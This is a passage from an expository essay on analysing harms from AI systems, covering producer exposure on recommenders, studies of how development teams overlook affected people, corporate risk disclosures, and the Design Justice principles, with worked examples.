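Other evidence suggests that exposure affects how much creators produce. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) summarises two studies with field experiments on large video platforms. In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* (Hu, Huang and Zhang), creators who got extra exposure made more videos of no lower quality. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues), recommending popular videos made people watch more but could reduce the number of new videos. Yao and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, add that sending more traffic to popular creators on Instagram often made less prominent creators less active, though they give no figures because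 of a confidentiality agreement.

A short test can also miss lasting effects. One video platform temporarily promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that late-night use rose by 14.75% and that app use was still higher weeks after the campaign ended. The recommender had apparently learned from the clips that these users liked celebrity videos. A temporary boost for small producers could likewise keep affecting the ranking after it ends, so a platform should continue measuring the effects on all producers, including those it did not boost.

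### What is a producer owed?

Whether low exposure counts as harm depends on what the producer was entitled to. The table applies four views of what that is to producers A and B.

| What a producer is owed | Exposure of A and B that satisfies it | Sign of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 815 and 815 | Any gap between producers |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | About 821 and 810 | Unequal exposure per unit of merit |
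| A minimum, here 500 | 1,000 and 631, among others | A producer below the minimum |
| Notice and reasons | Any | A change without warning or explanation |

Equal exposure is the default target in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026). Its main advantage is that nobody has to judge merit, so a producer's early bad luck can't count against her. But it can show users items they don't want, and it is easy to exploit because a producer with a thousand accounts gets a thousand shares of exposure.

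Exposure in proportion to merit reduces a ranking's usefulness to users less when items differ greatly. A single ranking can't divide attention in exact proportion to merit, so *equity of attention*, described in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), requires the proportion to hold over many rankings. Merit is also hard to measure. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) observes that researchers often use relevance as a proxy for an item's worthiness, a concept that remains undefined. Relevance scores can also reflect the unfairness that the rule is meant to correct. Singh and Joachims note that the women's scores might be slightly lower only because 3% of employers are biased against women.

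A guaranteed minimum of exposure suits new creators. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that a guaranteed trial and a published standard for further promotion would give them a reason to invest in quality. But the guarantee takes up more places in users' feeds as uploads grow. Kwai receives over 4 million videos a day, so showing each one to 200 people would take over 800 million places a day. A low minimum also doesn't help an established news site that loses 80% of its readers but remains above the minimum.

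One approach requires platforms only to give producers notice and reasons for decisions that affect them. Its supporters can argue that nobody has a right to an audience. The UK's new rules for Google mostly take this approach. Compliance is easy to measure, for example by counting days of warning and complaints answered, but a platform can comply and still ruin a producer.

Singh and Joachims think the measure of harm to producers should depend on what the system ranks, since a library book has a weaker claim to attention than a job applicant. For music and video, a small minimum of exposure for newcomers, combined with notice for established producers, seems the best starting point because neither requires an accurate measure of merit. Job applicants have a stronger claim to exposure in proportion to merit, because a high ranking can decide who gets an interview. An employer that ranks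 them this way still has to check whether its relevance scores are biased.

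## Why do development teams miss affected people?

A development team can miss affected people by failing to notice them, by noticing them but leaving them out of scope, or by listing them but never consulting them.

For example, a streaming service's software might wrongly flag a human musician's song as AI-generated. The team that builds the software could miss the musician in any of these ways.

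| Failure | What happens at the streaming service |
|---|---|
| Nobody notices the group | The team thinks only about listeners and fraudsters |
| Someone notices it but leaves it out of scope | An engineer mentions wrongly flagged musicians, and the team decides they are another department's problem |
| The team lists it but consults nobody in it | The assessment names the musicians and promises them an appeal form, but nobody asks a musician how she would learn that her song had been flagged |

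The musician loses listeners in every case, but the remedy depends on how the team failed. Adding "wrongly flagged musicians" to a checklist helps a team that hadn't thought of them, but does little for one that had and lacked the time to run the tests.

Researchers who study development teams rarely distinguish between groups that a team considered but dropped and groups it never thought of. They rely mostly on interviews and surveys, in which practitioners can explain why they dropped a group. The evidence is weakest for groups that nobody considered, because practitioners can't describe them.

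### Nobody thinks of them

Müller and colleagues interviewed seven software professionals for a 2022 study, before the boom in generative AI. They showed each participant a newspaper article about Robert Williams's arrest, then asked how the participants identified indirect stakeholders in their own projects. Six of the seven agreed that the industry needs to handle the problem better.

The interviewees gave several reasons why projects overlook affected people. Software firms build what their customers expect, and customers mostly think about outsiders when regulators require it. Two business analysts whose customers work in more strictly regulated industries said those customers usually knew about privacy, fraud and security concerns. Budgets and deadlines also limit the search for affected people. One systems engineer thought involving indirect stakeholders was often unrealistic and that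 governments should protect them instead. Engineering culture can also hinder the search. A requirements engineer said technical experts had rejected her methods for finding out what people need as "academic".

Most of the interviewees knew of no standard or guideline for finding indirect stakeholders. They suggested general techniques such as brainstorming, interviews and personas, which are fictional profiles of typical users. But a team can interview only people it has already identified, and Müller and colleagues point out that those people may not lead it to the others. Academic methods for finding them existed, but the researchers knew of no reports that companies had used them.

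With only seven participants, the study can't show how often projects overlook indirect stakeholders. The participants' agreement that the problem matters is also weak evidence, because almost anyone who had just read about Williams would agree. The study is more useful as a list of possible causes, several of which larger studies also found.

Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 researchers with industry experience across 12 technology companies. Many thought about harm mainly when they knew a product would use their work. Even then, they often considered only existing customers and the people the product was meant for. One researcher, who worked on faster graphics, saw no need to consider society because the results were tools for other researchers.

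Others couldn't tell whom their work would affect because they didn't know where it would be used. A researcher who worked on making mobile apps accessible said that non-disclosure agreements between teams often hid whether a product team would adopt the results. Anyone who builds a general-purpose component faces this difficulty. The same face-matching model could unlock a phone or search a police database, and only the second use puts someone like Williams at risk of arrest.

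Practitioners may also miss people because of what they assume harm looks like. In 2025, De Miguel Velazquez outlined a project that would use a survey and interviews to study the assumptions practitioners draw from their own lives, their organisations and the media. It also aims to work out how responsible AI tools could help practitioners question them.

### Someone notices them, but nobody owns the problem

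The evidence is better for groups that teams notice and then drop. For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who work on AI at a large software company, where the researchers also worked. They asked about people with disabilities, who may use a product or appear in its output. One manager described an image model that portrayed a disabled person as an angry old man in a wheelchair.

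A safety analyst said that the company tested its models for problems with gender, race and religion, but that disability "was never a focus area". When a researcher suggested adding it to test plans, partner teams usually ignored the suggestion or crossed it off, sometimes citing a lack of resources. These teams can't have left out disabled people because they were unaware of them, since the researcher had raised the issue.

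Part of the problem was that the company had separate guidelines for accessibility and responsible AI. The accessibility guidelines covered conventional screens and apps, with requirements such as captions. The responsible AI guidelines covered harmful output, but the documents reviewers used contained few examples about disability. Employees weren't sure which guidelines applied to an offensive picture of a disabled person, or whether such a problem should delay a launch.

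Nobody was sure who should pay for fixes. When one product had an accessibility fault, the software and hardware teams each said the other should fix it, and a manager compared the problem to a hot potato. Generative AI involves more parties. One group builds the model, another builds an application with it, and an outside customer may then use the application to produce a harmful picture.

Many of the researchers whom Deng and colleagues interviewed thought that product teams should assess the harms, since those teams decide how to use the research. That is reasonable if the product team knows about the risk and has time to investigate it, but if the team assumes that the researchers have already done so, nobody assesses the harms.

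Some people kept quiet about harms they had foreseen. A junior researcher had considered how people, especially those under 18, might misuse a face-swapping algorithm, but didn't want to be a "buzz killer" when the manager was excited about it. Another said layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising possible harms with their managers. An outsider who read only the written assessments would wrongly conclude that nobody had thought of these risks.

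### What 107 assessments found at a streaming company

Written assessments can help teams notice an affected group. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, analysed 107 assessments by teams at a large audio-streaming company and interviewed eight employees about the process. The form included a question about whether a system might produce unequal outcomes for "creators or listeners", and the teams named specific harms to musicians. For example, one system made compilations only for artists who had released a minimum number of tracks. Other teams noted that favouring popular artists could keep newer and independent ones from building an audience.

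These teams had therefore noticed producers, whom research on recommender systems has mostly neglected. But nearly all the harms that Ashar and colleagues report fell on the two groups named in the form. Songwriters and concert venues don't appear, although a change in recommendations can affect them too. The researchers may have left out some rarer answers, but the wording of the question quite likely influenced whom the teams considered.

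Teams found it harder to act on the answers. They often lacked the time and engineers to run the recommended tests, and other product work competed for both. They had no agreed measures of harm or thresholds for deciding when a difference between creators was large enough to fix. Many systems also depended on upstream systems, and a team that found a problem there had trouble persuading the owners to prioritize it.

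Ashar and colleagues credit the assessments with improvements to search and recommendations, but they don't give figures showing how much creators benefited. They also acknowledge that the process did not directly engage people who might have been harmed, so a team could describe a musician's problem in detail without speaking to a musician.

### Listed but never consulted

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared what guidance recommends with what companies do in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil-society groups, but no companies. Twenty-six of the organisations favoured involving stakeholders to share power over decisions, and 22 to anticipate risks.

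The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Each survey respondent answered most questions about one system they had worked on.

| Group | Respondents whose system affected it | Respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

The two columns overlap even less than they appear to. The detailed results imply that 42 respondents expected their system to affect non-users, and only 6 of them involved any. Of the 37 who expected it to affect the public, 3 involved the public. Another 8 respondents said they had involved affected non-users but had not said that their system affected any. Perhaps they had consulted people and found no effect, but some may have misread a question.

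These respondents had noticed the people affected, so a lack of awareness can't explain most of the gap. The survey doesn't show whether anyone included them in a formal assessment or deliberately left them out, and it didn't measure how badly each system affected people. Some of the gap may be harmless, since a team whose software slightly changes the adverts on a website may have a good reason not to consult the public.

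When companies involved outsiders, they mostly chose people who could help them sell the product. Typical end users took part in 58% of cases and experts in the relevant field in 23%. Asked why they involved people, 58% of respondents chose understanding stakeholders' needs, while 11% chose giving some control to the people affected.

Consultation also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%). None of the ten interviewees described working out a system's purpose with its intended users or affected non-users. In the streaming example, a musician who joined at the prototype stage could improve the appeal form, but would probably be too late to argue that a person should check each flagged song before it disappears from recommendations.

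Eight of the ten interviewees said findings from such work could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but managers were interested only in the possible damage to the company's reputation. Consultation would not have helped much in that case, because the managers already knew about the risks.

The survey is an imperfect guide to the industry. Most respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and over three-quarters had worked on AI for three years or less. Junior staff may not know whom another department consulted, which would make the figures for involvement too low. On the other hand, the recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it may have attracted people unusually keen on it.

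### Does expecting harm make consultation more likely?

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether respondents were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it.

| Group | Involved when respondents expected an effect | Involved when they did not | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 14% | 9% | 0.375 |
| The general public | 8% | 2% | 0.113 |
| Typical end users | 62% | 45% | 0.101 |

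A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and none of these differences meets that threshold. Kallina and colleagues conclude that whether a company involved people was independent of whether its system affected them.

That conclusion goes too far, because so few respondents involved non-users or the public that the test could easily have missed a real difference. The rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in involvement when respondents expected an effect runs from 7 percentage points less to 17 more for non-users, and from about 3 less to 15 more for the public. The test did not detect a difference even for ordinary users, where it would be surprising if there were none.

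The survey supports the conclusion that companies rarely involve non-users or the public, even when their own staff expect the system to affect these groups. Expected harm may still make consultation somewhat more likely.

### Why consultation falls through

Some teams try to consult affected people and fail. A researcher whom Moharana and colleagues interviewed wanted to study how employees with assistive technology used the company's internal IT support. The company required an approval process meant to protect research participants. It took so long that the team moved on to other priorities before it ended, and the employees never took part.

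Recruitment targets can also give a false sense of coverage. One team aimed for 10% of participants in its studies to have a disability. In a study of 20 people, that means two people, who can't represent everyone who is blind, deaf or unable to use their hands. Another team wanted to consult people with limb differences because an image model had depicted them badly. The company's standard recruitment form couldn't identify them because it asked only three questions about disability, and the team couldn't find a suitable group among employees either.

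Missing data can hide the people nobody consulted. A data scientist found some unintelligible speech recordings, which a colleague said probably came from users with speech disabilities. The data scientist had no way to confirm this and no plan for handling such recordings, and so left them out of the analysis. Another data scientist pointed out that people who can't use a voice product may also be unable to give feedback about it. Receiving few complaints from disabled users would therefore be very weak evidence that such a product works for them.

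All 25 interviewees worked for the same company, and the researchers usually spoke to only one person per team, so they couldn't check most accounts against a colleague's. Start-ups may have less trouble with slow approvals, but they are also less likely to have an accessibility expert.

### Which harms cost the company money?

Commercial incentives help explain why companies do little about affected groups they have noticed. Filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, offer some evidence about these incentives. Registered companies must disclose their *material* risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or keep shares.

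Under *financial materiality*, harm to other people counts only if it could also hurt the company, for instance through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Under *impact materiality*, a company should disclose serious risks to people even if they never cost it anything. A rule that requires both is called *double materiality*.

Suppose a change to a search engine costs 100 small publishers $50,000 each. Their combined loss is $5 million, and some of them may close. For a search company with annual revenue of $300 billion, $5 million is less than 0.002% of revenue, and the company loses that amount only if someone makes it compensate the publishers. The harm is serious under impact materiality but negligible under financial materiality.

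Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings that the companies involved made before and after each one. They sorted both incidents and disclosures into 24 types of risk. An incident counted as missed if the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. By this measure, the disclosure rate was 67% for system failures, such as errors and security flaws, and 2% for social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

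The results also varied with who was harmed:

| Harmed party | Incidents whose type of risk the company did not disclose |
|---|---|
| Individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Groups of people | 53% |
| Society | 78% |

The obvious explanation is that teams overlook victims who can't make the company pay. A manufacturer may face a lawsuit and a recall if its driver-assistance software causes a crash, but nobody has much of a legal claim if disinformation makes everyone slightly worse informed. Fraud fits this explanation too. Companies missed 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved scammers who used a platform's AI or advertised on the platform. The victims lose money, but the law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

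Companies missed nearly all social system harms, including those that affected an identifiable person or organisation, so the number of victims doesn't seem to matter most. The Turkish news sites that lost their readers were easy to identify, but they had little prospect of making Google pay. Differences in candour between companies don't explain the gap either, since Alphabet had already disclosed the relevant risk for 66% of its system failures but for none of its social system harms.

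Companies can change what they disclose fairly quickly. Before 2024 they missed 85% of incidents that demeaned or stereotyped social groups, and since then they have missed only 3%. The change followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with new rules in Europe and the US. Allmendinger and colleagues can't separate the effects of these events. Meanwhile, the share of social system harms that companies missed fell only from 99% to 96%.

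A missing disclosure doesn't prove that a company's engineers overlooked the harm, because the company may have known about it and correctly judged that investors wouldn't care. Allmendinger and colleagues also couldn't observe what each incident cost. The filings are weak evidence about whom teams notice, but fairly good evidence about which harms companies treat as their own problem. A manager responsible for the company's finances has less reason to fund work on other harms.

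Regulation may lead teams to involve lawyers and auditors more reliably than the people affected. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, 17% of respondents in regulated industries involved an outside firm to assess risks, compared with 2% elsewhere, and 59% involved their legal team, compared with 29%. Respondents in regulated industries also involved affected non-users more often (17% against 5%), but that difference was not significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons they had made. They were no more likely to involve the general public.

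### Whom do AI safety papers mention?

Teams also learn from published research which harms to look for. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The models identified 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

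One objection is that the study's definitions determined much of this result in advance. The study defines ethics research as work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety research as work on highly capable systems, including risks such as misuse and loss of control. A paper about social bias in a language model normally counts as ethics, so it can't raise the number of safety papers that mention race. The comparison of 11% with 78% has the same problem. That comparison also excludes catastrophic risk unless the abstract mentions some other harm to people, so a paper on preventing a biological attack might not count as being about harm to people.

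Silva and Oduro concede that the classification of research on race is partly true by construction, and offer three checks that are meant not to depend on it:

- **How often safety papers mention race.** This check still depends on the definitions, because they determine which papers count as safety papers.
- **The words used for racial harm.** Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the harm in the language of safety. The models coded this separately from the field, so it is better evidence that researchers treat racial harm as a different subject.
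- **Where the papers appear.** Three ethics conferences published 55% of the papers on race but only 2.5% of all the papers. This doesn't depend on the definitions either, but it is hardly surprising that researchers send work on discrimination to conferences about ethics.

About 1% of safety papers studied people, compared with roughly 10% of ethics papers, and 0.4% audited a system, compared with roughly 5%. Most safety papers measured a model's performance with automated tests, and over a third examined its internal workings. Such work can be valuable, but it does little to help a development team find out whom its system affects.

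Silva and Oduro attribute the neglect of racial harm to anti-Blackness in the Western idea of who counts as human, and argue that AI safety has inherited this idea. The counts can't be used to test that explanation. A simpler explanation is that two fields have divided the work, which needn't leave anyone out if companies read work from both. But Silva and Oduro argue that companies don't give the two fields equal weight. Most safety frameworks published by leading AI developers require extra safeguards for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

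The division of labour between safety and ethics research works least well when a safety measure causes the harm. Several of the papers on race found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models less offensive, worked badly for speakers of African American English. The papers presented this as ethics research. A team that builds such a filter but reads only safety papers could easily miss these findings, and might never consider that its work could hurt those speakers.

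## What does Design Justice ask of a harm analysis?

Design Justice is a movement for design led by the people design usually disadvantages. Companies that involve outsiders mostly ask them to test a prototype. Supporters of Design Justice want affected people to help decide what to build, or whether to build anything, and to control the result.

The design justice movement began in the summer of 2015, when thirty designers, artists, technologists and community organisers held a workshop at the Allied Media Conference in Detroit to draft shared principles. The organisers thought that projects described as "design for good" relied too heavily on good intentions, and that well-meaning designers could reproduce existing inequalities without noticing. The network that grew out of the workshop revised the draft in 2017 and released the current ten principles in 2018. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a member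 of the network's steering committee who taught at MIT, explains the ideas at length in *Design Justice* (2020) and credits the network with them.

### The ten principles

The table groups the principles of the Design Justice Network (2018) by what they govern. The numbers are the network's own.

| What they govern | The principles in brief |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Design should sustain and heal communities and help free them from oppression (1). Its effect on a community matters more than the designer's intentions (3). Solutions should exploit nobody, and should reconnect people with the earth and each other (9). |
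| Who is heard | The voices of people directly affected by the outcome are central (2). Everyone is an expert on their own experience and has something to contribute (6). |
| The designer's role | The designer is a facilitator, not an expert (5). Change comes out of an accountable, accessible and collaborative process, not just at the end of it (4). |
| What to share or leave alone | Designers share their knowledge and tools (7). Communities lead the work and control what comes of it (8). Before proposing anything new, designers look for what already works, and they respect traditional, Indigenous and local knowledge (10). |

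Under principle 3, a team can't answer a complaint by explaining its intentions. In the design magazine AIGA Eye on Design, the network's steering committee gives the example of Giggle, a social media app for women and girls that scanned new users' faces to keep men out. The committee says Giggle's creators wanted a space free from sexual harassment, but the scan excluded many trans women and girls, and AI systems are especially likely to misjudge the gender of Black women.

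Principle 8 is probably the furthest from ordinary practice. In most impact assessments, a company may listen to a community but makes the decision itself. Taken literally, principle 8 would let the community say no. *The urban right to AI* (2026) also treats Design Justice as a claim to decision-making power, and warns that much public participation stops at informing or consulting people.

### A body scanner with two buttons

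Costanza-Chock begins the book with a security check at Detroit's airport in June 2017. It worked like this:

1. An officer looked at the traveller and pressed a blue button for male or a pink one for female.
2. The scanner measured the contours of the traveller's body, and software compared them with a statistical norm for the chosen sex.
3. If part of the body differed too much from the norm, a screen highlighted that area in yellow on the outline of a person.
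4. An officer of the same gender as the traveller appeared to be then searched the traveller by hand.

Costanza-Chock is trans and nonbinary. The software flags the groin if the officer presses "female" and the chest if the officer presses "male". That day it flagged the groin. A male officer announced that he would do the search, but a female officer stopped him and asked which of them Costanza-Chock preferred. Costanza-Chock preferred neither, but that wasn't an option. The female officer did the search while other passengers watched.

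The buttons, the software and the search policy were all designed on the assumption that every traveller had one of two kinds of body, so the harm occurred without any obvious malfunction. A test on travellers who fitted that assumption would not have revealed the problem, and an analyst who wrote "travellers: delay" would have missed the humiliation. One person's account can't show how often this happened, but the design made it likely for anyone whose body matched neither norm. Costanza-Chock says most trans people know about the problem and most other travellers don't. If so, an analyst could have learned of it by asking a few trans travellers.

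Airport security also burdens other groups. Officers often search Black women's hair, and travellers who wear headwraps or use prostheses also face extra scrutiny. Someone who belongs to several of these groups can face several burdens at once. Costanza-Chock, a white US citizen who worked at MIT, did not fear detention or deportation, but a trans immigrant flagged by the same software might have had reason to.

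*Intersectionality* is the idea that race, class, gender and other divisions combine, so looking at each one separately can miss what happens to people who belong to several groups. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw first published the term in 1989. In one case she examined, Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The court saw no sex discrimination because the company hired white women, and too little evidence of race discrimination because it hired Black men, so the Black women were left without a claim.

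The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins introduced the *matrix of domination* in 1990 to describe how systems such as racism, sexism and class inequality interlock. Everyone receives a mix of penalties and privileges from these systems, as Costanza-Chock did at the airport. Collins adds that people experience oppression in their own lives, in their communities and through institutions. A third button on the scanner could spare individual travellers a false alarm, but the institution would still have a search policy with only two genders.

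An analyst can use the matrix to look for people and causes that a list of roles leaves out. The matrix has no severity scale, so it can't show which of two harms is worse.

### What a check by race and by gender can miss

Suppose an employer tests a face recognition lock on 2,000 staff, counts how often it wrongly keeps someone out, and accepts a gap of up to two percentage points between groups.

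| Group | People | Wrongly refused | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 500 | 24 | 4.8% |
| All men | 1,500 | 45 | 3.0% |
| All Black staff | 500 | 24 | 4.8% |
| All white staff | 1,500 | 45 | 3.0% |
| **Black women** | **100** | **12** | **12.0%** |
| Black men | 400 | 12 | 3.0% |
| White women | 400 | 12 | 3.0% |
| White men | 1,100 | 33 | 3.0% |

The lock passes the check by gender and the check by race, with a gap of 1.8 points in each. But it refuses Black women four times as often as anyone else. Because they make up only a fifth of the women and a fifth of the Black staff, the averages for both groups mostly reflect other people's experience.

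Costanza-Chock cites *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that facial analysis tools performed best on images of white men and worst on images of Black women. They first had to build a new test set with a wider range of skin tones.

Checking combinations of attributes takes more data. With 12 errors among 100 Black women, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 20%. Five yes-or-no attributes produce 32 subgroups, some of which may contain hardly anyone. If the true error rate for a subgroup is 12% and only ten of its members take part in the test, the test has a 28% chance of finding no errors. The plaintiffs Crenshaw wrote about had a similar problem, because when courts limited them to statistics on Black women, the numbers were typically too small to prove discrimination. For very small subgroups, a few interviews may reveal more than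 an error rate.

Equal error rates also don't show that anyone should use the system. ProPublica found that software for predicting reoffending more often wrongly rated Black people than white people as likely to reoffend. Much of the debate that followed was about whether the software was biased and how to fix it. Costanza-Chock, who takes a prison abolitionist position, would rather reduce pretrial detention than pay for fairer predictions. Even an analyst who supports prisons should compare a system with the option of not using it.

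### Four questions for an analyst

In February 2019 the network's Toronto group helped run a workshop on a plan by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to build a data-driven neighbourhood on the city's waterfront. Participants asked who would benefit, who would be harmed and who was taking part. The plan promised financial tools to support affordable rental housing, but a coalition of local groups argued that it would legitimise surveillance and speed up the displacement of working people. The network's steering committee, writing in AIGA Eye on Design, credits the coalition with the company's later withdrawal, although the pandemic may also have contributed.

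Under Principle 10, the analyst also asks what already works. Suppose a hospital wants to buy AI software that interprets for patients who don't speak English.

| Question | A quick answer | What a closer look might find |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | Doctors and IT staff | No patient had a say in whether to buy the software |
| Who benefits? | Patients, who wait less | The hospital, which pays for fewer hours of interpreting |
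| Who is harmed? | Patients, if a translation is wrong | Speakers of rare dialects, interpreters who lose work, and children who step in when the software fails |
| What already works? | Nobody asked | Bilingual nurses, and volunteers who go to appointments with their neighbours |

The last question can change the whole project. If the volunteers do the job well but can't afford the bus fare, the hospital might help more patients by paying their fares than by buying software.

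Sometimes the right choice is not to build the system, which Costanza-Chock treats as a legitimate outcome. But stopping the software doesn't always stop the harm. In 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security sought software to predict from people's social media profiles whether they would be good or bad immigrants. After civil liberties and immigrant rights advocates objected, the department said such a system was beyond current capabilities. It then decided to spend more than $100 million on 180 people to monitor immigrants' profiles by hand. An analyst who counted only the algorithm's harms would have considered this a success and missed the harm from manual monitoring.

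### "Directly impacted" does not mean "direct stakeholder"

Principle 2 is about people "directly impacted" by a design, where "directly" refers to the effect on a person's life. Value Sensitive Design has a similar term, "direct stakeholders", but it means people who interact with the system or its output.

Robert Williams was directly impacted when Detroit police arrested him, but he was an indirect stakeholder of the face recognition software. The technician who ran the search was a direct stakeholder, though it may not have affected them much. A police department that tried to follow principle 2 by inviting its direct stakeholders to a meeting would be inviting its own staff. An analyst can avoid this confusion by recording how each person interacts with the system and, separately, how it could affect them.

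### The dispute with Value Sensitive Design

Costanza-Chock regards Value Sensitive Design as an important advance but has several objections. It directs designers to consider values without specifying which ones to support. It leaves the professional designer's position unquestioned and doesn't require an analysis of who gains materially from a design. It also doesn't call for communities to take part in design, let alone control it.

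Philosophers have also criticised the method for leaving the choice of values open. According to *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025), Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that asking stakeholders for their values can't separate moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". In the plaza study, for instance, office workers might want a pleasant view and passers-by might want privacy, but listing these wants doesn't show whose claim is stronger. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) makes the related criticism that the method doesn't specify who decides what counts as "better".

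Some designers respond by adding a moral theory. *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* (Maocheia-Ricci and Law, 2026) proposes choosing a political philosophy that suits the community, turning its basic goods into values, and then following the usual stages of Value Sensitive Design. Its example starts with five goods from the philosopher John Rawls, such as freedom of movement, and income and wealth. It adds a sixth from Eva Kittay, being cared for when dependent and supported when caring for dependants. A team that used this list for a care robot would have to consider both the father who needs care and the daughter who looks after him.

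The proposal is a short workshop paper with a hypothetical example, so it shows only how such a method might work. The method would help a team justify its choice of values. But if the designers choose the philosophy, they are still in charge, and that professional control is a large part of what Costanza-Chock objects to.

The objection about participation is partly unfair. Researchers who use Value Sensitive Design often survey or interview the people affected, as they did on the plaza. The method also includes a tool called Stakeholder Tokens. *About VSD*, a page on the method's website, describes it as a way to identify direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders. The objection about control is much stronger. The passers-by could tell the researchers that they disliked the camera, but answering a survey didn't give them the power to take it down.

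Leading supporters of Value Sensitive Design accept much of this. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) reports on a week-long meeting of 41 researchers. Those who wrote about power acknowledged that the method's theory and projects had "not directly addressed" it. They added that researchers exercise power when they decide whom to listen to and what counts as a finding.

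*Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design* (Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues, 2024) applies this criticism to the plaza study. Because the researchers started from one camera in one place, they spoke only to people on a university campus. That may have overrepresented privileged people and left out those with the most to fear from cameras, such as communities that the authorities already watch closely.

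Design Justice and Value Sensitive Design can work together. In *Social Justice-Oriented Interaction Design*, Dombrowski, Harmon and Fox (2016) say that their justice-oriented approach differs from Value Sensitive Design but is often compatible with it. An analyst could use the categories of Value Sensitive Design to list stakeholders, then use Design Justice to ask which of them have any power over the decision.

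### Who speaks for a community?

Design Justice gives authority to communities, but a community can't attend a meeting. Someone has to represent it, and the people with the time and confidence to do so may not be typical. (Attending also has costs, which can be hard for the poorest members to bear.)

In the hospital example, the chair of a local immigrant association might defend the human interpreters, whom he knows and trusts. A woman in the same community who wants to tell a doctor about violence at home might prefer the software because the interpreter knows her family. She is unlikely to explain this at a public meeting. If the hospital hears only from the chair, it can follow principle 2 in good faith and still overlook her concern.

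Collins's work supports caution here. She argues that each group has only a partial view, which presumably applies to the leaders of a marginalised group as well. Costanza-Chock acknowledges a similar tension in writing alone about ideas that a movement developed.

Dismissing a spokesperson because she belongs to a subgroup would also be a mistake. In another case Crenshaw examined, a court rejected a Black woman's claim partly because it did not accept that she could represent all women at her company. In a third, the court compensated Black women but not other Black workers, because it found that Black women couldn't represent them. Nobody represents a whole community perfectly, so a team should hear from several people separately and offer some of them a private conversation.

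### What if marginalised groups disagree?

Costanza-Chock imagines a team that tests two designs with Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If both groups of women prefer one design and both groups of men prefer the other, the team must discuss the conflict and decide whose preferences to favour. This is better than averaging the scores, which would hide the conflict. But the team still makes the decision, which fits badly with the idea that the designer is only a facilitator. Design Justice's ten principles contain no rule for ranking one marginalised group's claim above another's.

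A harm analysis can sometimes resolve the conflict by comparing what each group stands to lose. If a patient conceals violence because she doesn't trust the interpreter, she could be seriously hurt, whereas a patient who finds the software irritating loses much less. The hospital could also offer both the interpreter and the software and let each patient choose. When a choice has to be the same for everyone, such as whether to put cameras in a public square, somebody will lose, and the analysis should record who lost and why.

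People also disagree about what justice requires. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) describes many ways to understand it. Costanza-Chock gives the example of software that recommends applicants for university places. A common way to test such software is to submit pairs of applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's gender, and check that it treats both alike. Costanza-Chock would also ask whether the students admitted reflect the population, and perhaps whether the university should admit more people from groups it used to exclude.

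*Equitable Inequity in Design Justice*, a HASTAC review of the chapter, objects that favouring marginalised groups rebuilds unequal barriers instead of removing them. Costanza-Chock would reply that treating everyone identically preserves the effects of past discrimination, but concedes that treating groups differently would often break US anti-discrimination law. A harm analysis can leave this argument unsettled and report both the paired test result and the share of applicants recommended from each group, because software may pass the test and still recommend very few applicants from a group whose schools prepared them badly.

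### What AI projects have done with the principles

*Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, a 2022 literature review, described research on Design Justice as only just emerging. Some AI projects have since applied Design Justice, but mostly on a small scale.

In *AMINA*, Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed (2026) designed an AI assistant with charities run by Iranian immigrants. Many of these groups are small and unregistered, and they organise through messaging apps, particularly Telegram. Sanctions on Iran make banks reluctant to handle even the humanitarian payments that the sanctions allow. Unregistered groups also can't use much of the software and support available to registered charities.

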